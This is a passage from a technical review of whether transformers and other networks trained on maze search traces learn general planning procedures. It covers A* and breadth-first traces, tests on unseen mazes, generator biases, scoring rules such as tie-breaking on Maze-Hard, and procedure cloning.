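# Do sequence models trained on search traces learn to plan? Evidence from unseen mazes

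## Mazes, search traces and what learning to plan would mean

A sequence model is a neural network that takes a string of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Large language models are sequence models, and most use the transformer, an architecture that passes tokens through a fixed stack of layers. Since 2022, researchers have also trained small transformers only on mazes. In many of these experiments, the training text for each maze contains a search trace followed by a plan. The trace records the steps a search algorithm took on that maze, including cells it explored and abandoned, and the plan is the final route from start to goal. After training, the model receives a new maze and generates its own trace, then a plan. The plans are often correct, but researchers still disagree about whether the model has learned a procedure that works on any maze or only regularities of its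 training mazes.

Mazes suit this question because a short program can compute the right answer and check every step leading to it, which nobody can do for the reasoning a large language model writes in English.

### Three ways to search a maze

A grid maze is a rectangle of cells, each either free or a wall, and the arrangement of these cells is its layout. A maze is also a graph in which every free cell is a node and an edge joins two free cells that share a side. A plan is a path through this graph. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) lists the wall cells by their coordinates, while the Alignment Forum post *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* lists pairs of connected cells, so that a wall is a missing pair. "Mesa-optimization" is the possibility that a trained network itself carries out a search for some objective. The post uses mazes because they offer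 many ways to make test conditions differ from training conditions.

The usual search algorithms keep a list of cells they have discovered but not yet explored, and they differ in which cell they explore next. Breadth-first search takes the oldest cell on the list. It reaches all cells one move from the start, then all cells two moves away, and so on, so it first reaches the goal by a shortest route. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) describes it as expanding a perimeter until the perimeter meets the goal, then backtracking to read off the route. Depth-first search takes the newest cell, so it follows one corridor to its end before backing up to the last fork. In a maze with loops, it may return a roundabout route.

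A* (pronounced "A star") explores the most promising cell next. It scores each cell n as f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n), the heuristic, estimates the number still needed. In grid mazes the heuristic is normally the Manhattan distance, which is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps discovered cells in an open list and explored cells in a closed list. It repeatedly moves the open cell with the lowest f to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, until the goal is in the closed list. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Semantics* that A* finds a shortest route whenever the heuristic is consistent, meaning that h(n) never exceeds the cost of moving to a neighbour plus that neighbour's h. Manhattan distance meets this condition because each move changes it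 by exactly one.

*Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) writes out the solution of each of 7.2 million 8×8 mazes in five ways: breadth-first search, depth-first search, A*, a breadth-first search that alternates between the start and the goal, and dead-end filling. Dead-end filling blocks every free cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats until no such cell remains. In a maze without loops, the remaining free cells form the route.

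### A* on a 3×3 maze, line by line

Lehnert and colleagues illustrate their trace format with a very small maze, and Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2025), in *Dualformer*, reuse it. Here S marks the start at (0,2), G the goal at (1,0), and # the two walls at (1,2) and (2,0):

```
       x=0  x=1  x=2
y=2     S    #    .
y=1     .    .    .
y=0     .    G    #
```

Each line of the trace has five tokens. The first is "create" when a cell is added to the open list, or "close" when it moves to the closed list. The next two are the cell's coordinates, and the last two are its g and h costs, each prefixed with "c" to distinguish costs from coordinates.

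| Trace line | f = g + h | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | The start enters the open list. The goal lies one column and two rows away, so h is 3. |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | 3 | The start is the only open cell, so A* explores it. |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | The cell below the start is its only free neighbour, because (1,2) is a wall. |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | 3 | Again there is only one open cell. |
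| create 0 0 c2 c1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | One free neighbour of (0,1) enters the open list. |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | So does the other. The start, also a neighbour, is already closed. |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | 3 | Two open cells tie at 3, and A* takes (0,0). |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | The goal enters the open list. |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | The goal ties with (1,1). A* takes the goal and stops. |

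The plan follows: "plan 0 2", "plan 0 1", "plan 0 0", "plan 1 0". A* builds it by going back from the goal through each cell's parent, the cell from which the search reached it, and then reversing the order.

The cell (1,1) enters the open list and never leaves it, and the cells (2,1) and (2,2) never appear. If A* had broken the first tie the other way, it would have closed (1,1), created (1,0) and (2,1), and returned a different route of the same length. So one maze can have several correct traces. Lehnert and colleagues build one dataset with fixed tie-breaking, where each maze has exactly one right answer, and another with random tie-breaking.

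### Learning by predicting the next token

In Lehnert and colleagues' experiments, the prompt gives the start, the goal and the walls, and the response gives the trace and the plan. At each position in the response, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average of −log p(correct next token | prompt, response so far). During training, the "response so far" always comes from the dataset, even where the model's own prediction would have been wrong. This is called teacher forcing. At test time, the model samples a token, appends it and continues from its own output. An early mistake then stays in the text that every later prediction depends on, and flawless training traces give the model no examples of recovering from one.

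This is a version of behavioural cloning, the oldest form of learning by imitation. As Yang and colleagues set it out, behavioural cloning takes an expert's recorded states s and actions a and fits a policy π, a rule from states to actions, by minimising the average of −log π(a | s). For a maze, s is the map with the current position and a is the next move. The expert's reasons for the move drop out. Yang and colleagues propose to clone the procedure as well: the model first predicts the intermediate states x₀, x₁, …, x_L of the expert's algorithm, each from the ones before it, and only then the action. Formally it learns

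p(a, x | s) = p(x₀ | s) · p(x₁ | x₀, s) · … · p(x_L | x₀ … x_{L−1}, s) · p(a | x, s).

Training on A* traces follows the same idea with text in place of numerical states.

The trace also lets the model do more computation before it answers, because a transformer does a fixed amount of work per token. The smallest model of Lehnert and colleagues has six layers each in the part that reads the maze and the part that writes the response. A solution-only model, one trained to give the plan directly, must choose the first turn after a single pass through those layers, even though the right choice may depend on a dead end twenty cells away. Nolte (2024) observes in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* that the ordinary training objective contains no explicit mechanism for looking several steps ahead. The trace for the 3×3 maze gives the model 45 tokens of work before the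 plan begins. Su and colleagues report that the traces of a model trained this way average more than 1,500 tokens on 30×30 mazes.

Each of those tokens takes little computation to produce. To write "create 1 1 c2 c1", the model has to find a neighbour of the last closed cell, check the prompt for a wall, add one to g and compute a distance. Choosing the next cell to close is harder because the trace contains no explicit open list. The model has to work out which cells have a "create" line but no "close" line yet, then pick the one with the lowest sum of g and estimated distance. Lehnert and colleagues describe the benefit as "on-demand computation" and contrast it with solution-only models, which must infer direct correlations between maze and plan, many of them spurious. This is a plausible explanation of why traces help, but not the only one. Extra tokens bring extra passes through the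 network whatever their content, and the training loss rewards matching the tokens regardless of how the model produces them.

### Four things a model might have learned

Suppose, then, that a trained model writes good plans. At least four different mechanisms could be responsible.

The model may solve a new maze by recalling a training maze that matches or nearly matches it. This is plausible for tiny mazes. There are 36 ways to put two walls in a 3×3 grid and 42 ways to choose a start and a goal among the remaining cells, so at most 1,512 such tasks exist. A 30×30 grid with 40 percent walls has more than 10²⁶⁰ layouts, and no training set covers a noticeable fraction of them. Recall can still matter for large mazes when a study uses few layouts. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) trains on depth-first searches in only 120 mazes, with 100 random start–goal pairs in each. Success on new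 start–goal pairs in those mazes would be little evidence of planning, so the test uses 45 unseen mazes.

A model that needs a lot of training data may be doing something close to memorization. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) trains a small transformer to predict what happens in mazes described as text, and finds that going from 3×3 to 4×4 and 4×5 mazes requires several times more training data, although the rules of movement are the same. The paper infers that the model does not learn the rules in a robust, reusable form. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a larger maze also means a longer input, and even a model that learns the true rules might need more examples to apply them to longer inputs.

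A second possibility is a shortcut, a rule that predicts the training data well without carrying out the search. Shortcuts exist because every study draws its mazes from a maze generator, an algorithm whose layouts share a typical structure. Lehnert and colleagues scatter walls at random over 30 to 50 percent of the cells. At the lower end of that range, heading for the goal and sidestepping obstacles should succeed fairly often. Valmeekam and colleagues use, among others, Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, where only one route joins any two cells. Dead-end filling always solves such mazes, but the 3×3 maze above has a loop. There, dead-end filling blocks (2,2) and then (2,1), and stops with a ring of four cells that still contains both routes to the goal. A network that had learned dead-end filling would therefore be indistinguishable from a perfect planner if it were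 tested only on mazes without loops.

Alternatively, the model may execute a search procedure in the trace. It would derive each line from the earlier ones by the rules of A*, then read the plan off the trace. Those rules do not depend on the generator, so a change of generator should not matter. Accuracy should fall gradually as searches get longer. If each token is right with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, a trace of 1,500 tokens is free of errors about 86 percent of the time and one of 3,000 tokens about 74 percent. Some decline with length is therefore compatible with a model that executes the procedure imperfectly, but a decline much steeper than the error rate on short traces would predict counts against the hypothesis.

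Finally, the model may carry out a different procedure inside its layers, making the trace a by-product or at most a source of extra passes through the network. Results from chess make this credible. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* trains networks of up to 270 million parameters to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess program that searches. The largest networks predict the value of moves on new boards quite accurately, though they do not reproduce Stockfish perfectly, and they reach an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against humans with no explicit search. Recall of stored positions cannot explain play at that level on new boards. However, the layers may judge positions very well without doing anything one would call a search.

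If a model searched a maze inside its layers, the number of layers would limit how far it could search. For example, if each layer extended a breadth-first search by one move, twelve layers would cover twelve moves. Lehnert and colleagues include a 30×30 maze only if its shortest route has at least 30 steps. To solve these mazes without help from its trace, a model would need a faster method or would have to spread the work over the tokens it writes. Its accuracy should drop sharply on mazes that require a longer search than its method can perform.

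Altered traces separate the last two hypotheses better than new mazes do. An experimenter can edit a trace while the model is generating it and see whether the plan changes accordingly. An experimenter can also train a model on swapped traces, which are real search traces paired with the wrong mazes. If traces help because the model executes A* in them, swapping should remove the benefit, because a trace from another maze contains no information about the current one. If the model still did well, that would show that traces can be useful without being meaningful. It would not show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them, because that model was trained differently and may use its traces.

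| What the model has learned | New layouts, same generator | New generator | Longer searches | Altered traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored layouts | Failure, except on near-copies | Failure | Failure | Plan does not change |
| Shortcut tied to one generator | Success | Failure where the regularity is absent | Failure where long routes break the regularity | Plan does not change |
| Search executed in the trace | Success | Success | Gradual decline as errors add up | Plan follows the edit; swapped training removes the benefit |
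| Procedure inside the layers | Success | Success if the procedure is general | Sharp drop past a certain depth | Plan largely unchanged |

New layouts from the old generator, the commonest test, rule out only stored layouts.

### Why "planning or pattern-matching" is too coarse

A sequence model could both match patterns and plan, although the question is often posed as a choice between the two. Each line of an A* trace follows a small pattern of copying a coordinate, adding one and checking for a wall. A network that completed these patterns reliably for thousands of tokens, on any maze, would be matching patterns at each token and running A* over the whole trace.

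A* is also not the only procedure that counts as planning. Valmeekam and colleagues use a program to replay each generated trace and check its validity, meaning whether every step obeys the algorithm's rules on the given maze. The program rejects a trace that enters a wall, creates a cell not adjacent to the last closed one, closes a cell that is not on the open list, or ends in a plan other than the one the trace implies. The errors they list do not include closing a cell whose f is not the lowest. A model could apparently pass this check by searching legally in a different order, in which case it would have learned to search but not learned A*.

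A single network can also solve mazes both with and without writing a trace. Su and colleagues trained a model on A* traces from which they randomly removed material: the "close" lines, the costs, some of the "create" lines, or the entire trace. At test time, one added token determines whether the model writes a trace first or outputs the plan directly. On unseen 30×30 mazes, at least one of 64 sampled plans was a shortest route in 97.6 percent of cases with a trace and in 80 percent without. A model of the same size trained only on solutions reached 30 percent. The same weights are used in both modes, so the traces cannot fully explain how the model solves mazes. The gap between 80 and 30 percent suggests that training on traces can improve the computation in the layers even when the model writes no trace.

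Generalisation is also a matter of degree. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) trains transformers by behavioural cloning on several search algorithms and tests them on problems harder than any in training. The models do well near the training range and worse further away. Neither memorised answers nor a flawless algorithm would produce this pattern, but a noisy procedure might, and so might a shortcut that fails more often the further a problem is from the training data. To tell these two apart, we need to know how fast performance falls, in what way the problems became harder, and what the traces look like when the plan goes wrong.

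## How to build a test on unseen mazes, and how it can mislead

A maze can be new to a model in several ways, and each rules out a different explanation for the model's success. The weakest test reuses a layout from training and changes only the start and the goal. Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (2023) ran this test and a harder one in *Can Large Language Models Be Good Path Planners?* They generated 836 layouts on a 6×6 grid, each with one to five obstacles, and fine-tuned language models on 24 start–goal pairs from each of 668 layouts. They then tested the models on new pairs in those layouts and on tasks from the 168 held-out layouts. A model that solves new pairs in a familiar layout must do more than recall complete tasks, but it may still have memorized the layout.

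A same-generator test, such as the one on the 168 held-back layouts, rules out the possibility that a model succeeds by recalling stored layouts, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts based on regularities in the generator's mazes. A new-generator test uses layouts from a generator that wasn't used in training, and it rules out only shortcuts based on regularities that the new mazes lack. For example, a model trained on one kind of loop-free maze and tested on another can still rely on the absence of loops.

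In a longer-search test, the mazes need more search steps or longer routes than any in training. Valmeekam and colleagues measure difficulty by the length of the A* trace. They train on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, with equal numbers in each band of 500, and test on traces of up to 4,500. In the trace format of the 3×3 example, every cost is a single token, so a search that goes further from the start than any training search needs cost tokens absent from the training traces. A larger grid likewise needs new coordinate tokens. Failure caused by these unfamiliar tokens can be mistaken for an inability to search. A cleaner test keeps the grid size and the range of costs the same and uses mazes where A* explores more cells. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) instead avoid the problem with a network that passes messages between neighbouring cells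 and has no parameter tied to a position. They can therefore train it on 30×30 mazes and test it on grids of up to 120×120.

All these tests score only the plan. Checking the trace step by step gives evidence about how the model arrived at it. Any trace that passes the checker of Valmeekam and colleagues comes with a legal plan by definition, so a high rate of correct plans after valid traces is not evidence of anything by itself. A correct plan after an invalid trace is informative, because the model cannot have produced it by faithfully executing the written search. The model might still have executed the search almost faithfully, since one misplaced cell in a dead end far from the route is enough to invalidate a trace of several hundred lines.

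The only way to test whether the plan depends on the trace is to alter the trace, either by swapping traces in the training data or by editing the trace while the model is writing. But an edited trace may be unlike anything in training, so a wrong plan may only show that the model can't handle unfamiliar input. The 3×3 maze suggests a way to avoid this problem, because it has two shortest routes and a correct trace for each. An experimenter can supply the trace that reaches the goal through (1,1) and check which route the plan takes. Both traces are legitimate A* searches, so if the model often wrote the other route, it probably wouldn't be getting its plan from the trace.

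### What the maze generators produce

Valmeekam and colleagues use five maze generators. Three of them work on a 15×15 lattice of cells embedded in a 30×30 grid. They open passages until the passages form a spanning tree, which connects every cell to every other without a loop.

| Generator | How it builds a layout | Typical structure |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's algorithm | Walks at random from an unvisited cell until it meets the maze built so far, erasing any loop in the walk | No loops; every spanning tree is equally likely |
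| Kruskal's algorithm | Takes the walls in random order and removes each one that separates two unconnected regions | No loops; many short branches and dead ends |
| Randomised depth-first search | Carves a passage to a random unvisited neighbour and backs up only when there is none | No loops; long corridors with few forks |
| Drunkard's Walk | Starts with solid wall and opens every cell that a random walk enters, until a set share is open | Open chambers and looping corridors |
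| Random walls with rejection | Puts walls on 30 to 50 percent of the cells, draws a start and a goal, runs A*, and tries again if the task is unsolvable, trivial or a duplicate | Scattered obstacles and many loops |

The last generator is the one Lehnert and colleagues used.

Even among loop-free mazes, different generators produce considerably different distributions. For example, a 2×2 lattice has four spanning trees, but depth-first search from a fixed corner can build only two of them, because it never backtracks while the current cell has an unvisited neighbour.

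The three loop-free generators also share properties unrelated to search. A spanning tree joins the 225 cells of the lattice by 224 passages, so every layout on the 30×30 grid has 449 free cells, 451 walls and no open 2×2 block. Prompts that list the walls are therefore all the same length. Random-wall mazes have between 270 and 450 walls, so their prompts are always shorter. A model trained on Wilson mazes may fail on random walls because it cannot handle loops, because it uses a shortcut that fails in open space, or because the prompts are shorter than those it was trained on. The Wilson-trained model of Valmeekam and colleagues solved 83.2 percent of Kruskal mazes and no random-wall mazes, which fits all three explanations.

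Rejecting mazes with no route from start to goal also affects which mazes end up in the test. On a large grid with independent random walls, the free cells break up into separate pockets once walls take up more than about 41 percent of the cells. Near 50 percent, most start–goal pairs have no route between them, and the generator keeps drawing until it finds a pair that does. The accepted mazes therefore tend to have fewer walls, or starts and goals that happen to be in the same pocket.

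### Copies, rotations and familiar patches

Whether a "new" layout really is new is partly a matter of counting. The matrix-tree theorem gives the number of loop-free mazes on a lattice. Take the matrix with each cell's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every pair of adjacent cells. The number of spanning trees is the product of its non-zero eigenvalues divided by the number of cells. For an n×n lattice, the eigenvalues are all the sums λᵢ + λⱼ, where

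λₖ = 2 − 2 cos(πk/n), for k = 0, …, n−1.

For n = 3 the λs are 0, 1 and 3, so the nine sums are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6. The product of the non-zero sums is 1,728, and dividing by 9 gives 192 mazes. For n = 4 the product is 1,605,632, and dividing by 16 gives 100,352. The same calculation for n = 5 gives 557,568,000 mazes.

Suppose a study draws 100,000 training mazes on a 4×4 lattice with Wilson's algorithm. The chance that a particular one of the 100,352 possible layouts is missing from training is (1 − 1/100,352)^100,000, or about 0.37. Training thus covers about 63 percent of all layouts, and about 63 percent of freshly drawn test mazes have a layout that also appears in training. Comparing complete prompts would miss nearly all of this overlap. Each layout allows 240 ordered pairs of start and goal, which makes 24 million possible tasks, so only 0.4 percent of test prompts would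 exactly match a training prompt. The intended same-generator test would mostly be a test of new starts and goals in known layouts. To prevent this, the experimenter has to divide the layouts between training and test before drawing any starts and goals.

On a 5×5 lattice, the same 100,000 mazes cover only 0.02 percent of the possible layouts, and a 15×15 lattice has more than 10¹⁰⁰ layouts. Checking for duplicates is still worthwhile, because generators that favour some layouts produce more repeats than these figures suggest. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) used randomised depth-first search to generate mazes in three sizes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing in each size. They found fewer than 0.5 percent duplicates within each training set and no overlap between the training and test sets.

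A test maze can also be a rotated or reflected copy of a training maze. Rotating and reflecting a square layout gives up to eight versions of it. In the 4×4 example, more than 99.9 percent of test layouts would have at least one version in the training set. The grids of Aghzal and colleagues are a simple example of the same effect. There are 36 ways to place one obstacle on a 6×6 grid, but only six if rotations and reflections count as the same. Swapping the start and the goal also produces a near-copy, with the same route in reverse.

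How much a rotated copy of a test maze in the training data helps depends on the model. For a network built to treat all eight rotations and reflections of a maze alike, a rotated copy is equivalent to an exact one. Salvatori and colleagues use such a network on N-Queens, a chess puzzle, and split the boards so that no test board is a rotation or reflection of a training board. Experimenters can take the same precaution with mazes by generating all eight versions of each layout and putting them on the same side of the split. A transformer that reads coordinates as tokens has no built-in way to recognise a rotated maze, but it can learn to if experimenters add rotated mazes to its training data.

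On 30×30 grids, whole training layouts are unlikely to reappear in the test set, but test mazes still resemble training mazes locally. Each grid contains 676 overlapping 5×5 patches, so 500,000 training mazes contain 338 million patches. There are only about 34 million ways to fill a patch with walls and free cells. A new random-wall maze therefore consists mostly of patches that already occurred in training, in a new arrangement. Switching to a generator with different local structure can reduce this overlap, but removing duplicate mazes can't.

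### What counts as a solved maze

Under exact match, the strictest scoring rule, a route counts only if it is the one stored with the maze. Other rules accept any shortest route, or any legal route to the goal. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking, as results from Aghzal and colleagues show under all three. In 2023 they prompted GPT-4 to alternate between reasoning and acting, with feedback about nearby obstacles and up to three attempts. On unseen layouts, 96.1 percent of its routes reached the goal, 87.1 percent were shortest routes and 55.1 percent matched the stored one. BART-large, a much smaller language model fine-tuned on A* routes, scored 94.1, 93.4 and 91.3 percent. GPT-4 was therefore 2 points ahead under the most lenient rule and 36 points behind under the strictest, although the comparison is rough because GPT-4 attempted only a sample of 336 tasks. Fine-tuning had taught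 BART which of several equally good routes A* returns, which helps it match the stored routes but has little to do with planning.

Valmeekam and colleagues accept any legal route. In a loop-free maze, this is almost as strict as requiring the shortest route, since the only other legal routes enter a side passage and come back. In a cave with open chambers, the same rule accepts many detours. The rule is therefore stricter for some maze generators than for others, so plan accuracies for different generators are not directly comparable.

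Allowing many attempts makes a test even more lenient. If each sampled plan is right with probability p, at least one of 64 is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴, which is 96 percent when p is only 0.05. Su and colleagues scored their models this way, and their 97.6 percent for plans generated after a trace could come from an average success rate per sample as low as 5.7 percent. The real rate is probably higher, because some mazes are likely to be much easier than others.

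Such a score is not necessarily inflated, because a short program can discard the illegal plans and keep the shortest of the rest without knowing the answer. But the score then measures the model and the program together. A model that selects by its own confidence may do worse. On mazes larger than those in training, Salvatori and colleagues added noise to several runs of their network and kept the run in which it was most confident. At every size, this did worse than a single run without noise. Even when they counted a maze as solved if any of 16 noisy runs was right, the score was only about as good as the single run's.

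### Maze-Hard and the tie-breaking problem

Exact match is most misleading on Maze-Hard, a benchmark of 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes on 30×30 grids with random walls. Wang and colleagues released it in 2025 with their Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It stores one shortest route for each maze, but most of the mazes have a huge number of them. An open 2×2 block of cells has two equally short ways between opposite corners, so a route that crosses ten such blocks has 1,024 variants. Salvatori and colleagues give a range of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ equally short routes for a Maze-Hard maze. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, found at least 512 in every maze they set aside for development. They report that the stored route is the one breadth-first search finds when it tries neighbours in the order down, left, right, up. To score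 a point, a model has to find a shortest route and also break ties as this search does.

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) shows how much accuracy can depend on that order. They trained the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about seven million parameters that repeatedly applies the same small block of layers and then marks each cell as on or off the route. Trained on the original mazes, it solved 84.6 percent of the test mazes. The model's published code enlarges the training set by rotating and reflecting each maze together with its stored route, and with this larger set accuracy fell to 11.7 percent. The rotated routes were still shortest routes, but they no longer followed the tie-breaking rule. For example, after a quarter turn clockwise, a route chosen in the order down, left, right, up follows the order left, up, down, right. Glass and colleagues then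 kept the rotated mazes but recomputed every route with the original rule, and accuracy rose to 94.5 percent, averaged over the best checkpoints of two runs.

Nothing in a maze indicates which of the eight versions of the rule produced its training route, but the test uses only one. If the eight versions always gave different routes, a perfect planner that followed one of them at random would score 12.5 percent. So a score of 11.7 percent does not show whether the network had lost the ability to find short routes. The network marks all cells at once, so conflicting training routes may have led it to mix pieces of several routes into something that is not a route. Exact match gives zero both to such a mixture and to a correct route that breaks ties differently from the test. The same problem affects ordinary results on the benchmark. Hoover and colleagues list five published accuracies between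 74.5 and 89.2 percent, but these figures do not show how many of the failures were correct routes with ties broken differently.

A more lenient scoring rule would fix the test but leave the same problem in training. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) points out that the usual training loss treats one arbitrary shortest route as the answer and penalises all the others. The paper's models, which also apply the same layers repeatedly, gained nothing from extra repetitions after training on Maze-Hard. A model that writes its route one token at a time is less affected, because it can pick one of several equally short routes and continue from there. Lehnert and colleagues could therefore break ties at random in their training data and accept any shortest route as correct.

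Huang and colleagues removed the ambiguity by building a benchmark called Maze-Unique, whose mazes have no loops, so only one route joins the start to the goal without retracing its steps. They drew start–goal pairs until the route had the desired length, and removed duplicates across the training and test sets of 1,000 mazes each. The routes average 120 cells, compared with 114 in Maze-Hard, so route length does not make the mazes easier. Models trained on these mazes did improve with more repetitions.

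But a model can solve a maze with a unique route by dead-end filling, an old shortcut that never compares the lengths of two routes. Hoover and colleagues trained a model with 18 parameters on Maze-Unique in 0.13 seconds, and it solved all 1,000 test mazes this way. It solved none of the mazes in Maze-Hard, which have loops. With 11 more parameters, the model could compute a quantity that falls with distance from the goal and learn a preference among directions. It then solved 999 of the 1,000 Maze-Hard test mazes.

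A model can thus score perfectly on Maze-Unique with a rule that fails when a maze offers two routes, and a model that plans well can score poorly on Maze-Hard. A better test would use mazes that have loops but only one shortest route. The experimenter could open a few extra walls in a loop-free maze, count the shortest routes from start to goal, and keep the maze if there is exactly one and a loop lies on it. Working outwards from the start, the experimenter can count the shortest routes to each cell by adding the numbers for its neighbours one step closer to the start.

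### How many mazes, and how many training runs

If a model solves 8 of 10 test mazes, the exact 95 percent binomial interval for its true accuracy is 44 to 97 percent. If it solves 800 of 1,000, the interval is 77 to 82 percent. Even a perfect score on ten mazes is compatible with an accuracy of 69 percent, because 0.69¹⁰ is about 0.025. A perfect score on 1,000 raises the lower limit to 99.6 percent. When two models are each tested on a separate set of 1,000 mazes, a three-point gap near 80 percent could still be due to chance. Testing both on the same mazes and counting those that only one of them solves gives a more precise comparison.

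These intervals assume that the test tasks are independent. Aghzal and colleagues used 5,040 test tasks on unseen layouts, but these came from only 168 layouts, with 30 start–goal pairs in each. If a model tends to solve all the tasks in one layout and fail all those in another, the margin of error for a success rate near 80 percent is closer to six points than to one.

The intervals also describe a single trained network, and results vary between training runs. Glass and colleagues trained the Tiny Recursive Model twice on the corrected Maze-Hard data. One run peaked at 94.0 percent and ended at 72.1, while the other peaked at 95.0 and ended at 93.8. They evaluated on the full test set 20 times during each run, so the average peak of 94.5 percent comes from checkpoints selected partly using the test mazes. Hoover and colleagues found even greater variation when they retrained Huang and colleagues'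 model on Maze-Unique, using the settings in the model's public code. Three runs that differed only in their random seed solved 100 percent, 99.6 percent and none of the test mazes.

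## Imitating snapshots of the search state

A search trace can list events in order, as the A* traces of Lehnert and colleagues do, or it can record the entire state of the search after every step. These snapshots are easier to imitate because a model can compute each one from the previous one alone. Yang and colleagues used them to teach a network breadth-first search, as a proof of concept for their method, procedure cloning.

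### Cloning breadth-first search

To choose a single move, the expert program runs a complete breadth-first search from the agent's cell. It keeps an array with one entry per cell, which records whether the search has reached the cell, by which move, and whether the program has passed through it again while backtracking from the goal. Yang and colleagues save the whole array each time the perimeter expands and after each step back. In the 3×3 maze from the first section, the first four arrays would look like this, with D and R for the moves down and right that first reached a cell:

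```
  x₀          x₁          x₂          x₃
S  #  .     S  #  .     S  #  .     S  #  .
.  .  .     D  .  .     D  R  .     D  R  R
.  G  #     .  G  #     D  G  #     D  R  #
```

The program then backtracks from the goal through (0,0) and (0,1) to the start. The start's entry finally holds "down", the first move of the route.

In its general form, procedure cloning lets every state depend on all the earlier ones. Here the latest array contains everything the search needs, so Yang and colleagues drop the rest:

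p(a, x | s) = p(a | x_L) · ∏ p(x_ℓ | x_{ℓ−1}) · p(x₀ | s), with ℓ running from 1 to L.

Here x₀ to x_L are the arrays, and s and a are still the map and the move. The simplification is exact only if the whole perimeter moves out by one cell from each array to the next. If each step expanded only one cell, the next array would depend on the order of the search's queue, which the arrays do not record. The arrays must also include the walls, because the network has no other input.

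On a new maze, the trained network runs in a loop:

1. Take the maze itself as the first array.
2. Feed the latest array to the network and use its output as the next array.
3. Repeat until the agent's own cell carries a backtracking mark.
4. Make the move stored in that cell, then start a new search from the new position.

If no mark appears within a set number of steps, the agent moves at random. When the goal is d moves away, the search takes d expansions and d steps back, so a complete route takes 2d + 2(d−1) + … + 2 = d(d+1) applications of the network. That is 12 for the 3×3 maze and 1,640 for a route of 40 moves.

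Yang and colleagues trained models on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes with long, tunnel-like corridors, using 16×16 and 32×32 grids. They used one expert route per training maze and tested on 10 unseen layouts from the same generator. On the larger grids, plain behavioural cloning never reached the goal in an unseen maze, although its success rate in the training mazes was close to 100 percent. Procedure cloning reached a 100 percent success rate on unseen layouts.

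The two methods differ in more than one way, and the other methods in the comparison help to separate the effects of these differences. One added random crops, shifts and zooms of the training mazes. Another, the auxiliary-loss control, trained the network to predict the search array as a side task but didn't use the prediction to choose the move. A third was the value iteration network, an older design that gives every cell a value, repeatedly updates it from the neighbouring cells, and uses the final values to choose the move.

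| Method | Learns from search states | Repeats a local computation | Unseen 32×32 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No | No | 0 percent |
| With data augmentation | No | No | No help, though it helped on 16×16 |
| With auxiliary loss | Yes | No | No help, though it helped on 16×16 |
| Value iteration network | No | Yes | Did not generalise |
| Procedure cloning | Yes | Yes | Generalised |

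With so few mazes, neither the extra supervision nor the repeated computation was enough alone. The failure of the value iteration network is the least conclusive of these results. Yang and colleagues attribute it to a lack of data, as the network's inventors had trained it on 5,000 mazes with seven routes each. Its 40 updates on the 32×32 grids may also have been too few, since each update carries information only to adjacent cells and a winding corridor can be longer than 40 cells.

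Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in AntMaze, a simulation in which a four-legged robot with eight joints walks through a maze. The expert uses breadth-first search to pick the next waypoint and a separate controller to walk to it. Procedure cloning imitated only the waypoint search, and a second network moved the joints. Procedure cloning consistently beat behavioural cloning and its two variants on 10 unseen layouts, in both 10×10 and 13×13 mazes. The auxiliary-loss variant did about as well as procedure cloning in the training mazes but worse in the unseen ones, so its weakness was in generalising, not in controlling the robot.

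### One local rule, applied many times

The grid experiment used a network with five convolutional layers rather than a transformer. Each layer computes a cell's new features from the 3×3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. Each entry of the next array therefore depends only on an 11×11 patch of the previous one.

Breadth-first search needs even less. An unreached free cell becomes reached if one of its four neighbours has been reached. Each cell is a wall, unreached or reached, so a cell and its neighbours have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, ignoring the recorded directions. A search with 30 expansions and 30 steps back on a 32×32 grid provides 60 × 1,024 = 61,440 examples of the update. A handful of mazes probably sufficed because an unseen layout contains almost no local combination that is missing from training.

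Familiar patches, which were a reason to distrust tests on new layouts in the previous section, are less of a problem here. The local rule is correct in every layout, so a network that has learned it will carry out breadth-first search in any layout where the loop runs it. The network has to learn the rule almost perfectly, though, because a cell wrongly marked as reached would start a false perimeter.

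So the complete system plans on unseen mazes, but the network contributes only the update. People chose what the array stores, wrote the loop and defined when it stops. They also chose an architecture with the adjacency of cells built in, whereas a transformer that reads coordinates as tokens has to learn it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a transformer can learn to search from a text trace. Yang and colleagues did train a transformer on miniature Atari games, but its targets were the best line of play that a tree search had found, in reverse order, rather than the states of the search.

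### Solving larger mazes by running longer

If pathfinding mostly requires repeated local updates, a network might learn a suitable rule without any snapshots. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) includes experiments with networks that apply one convolutional layer repeatedly and are trained only on finished shortest paths. A cellular automaton is a grid in which every cell changes by the same rule according to its neighbours.

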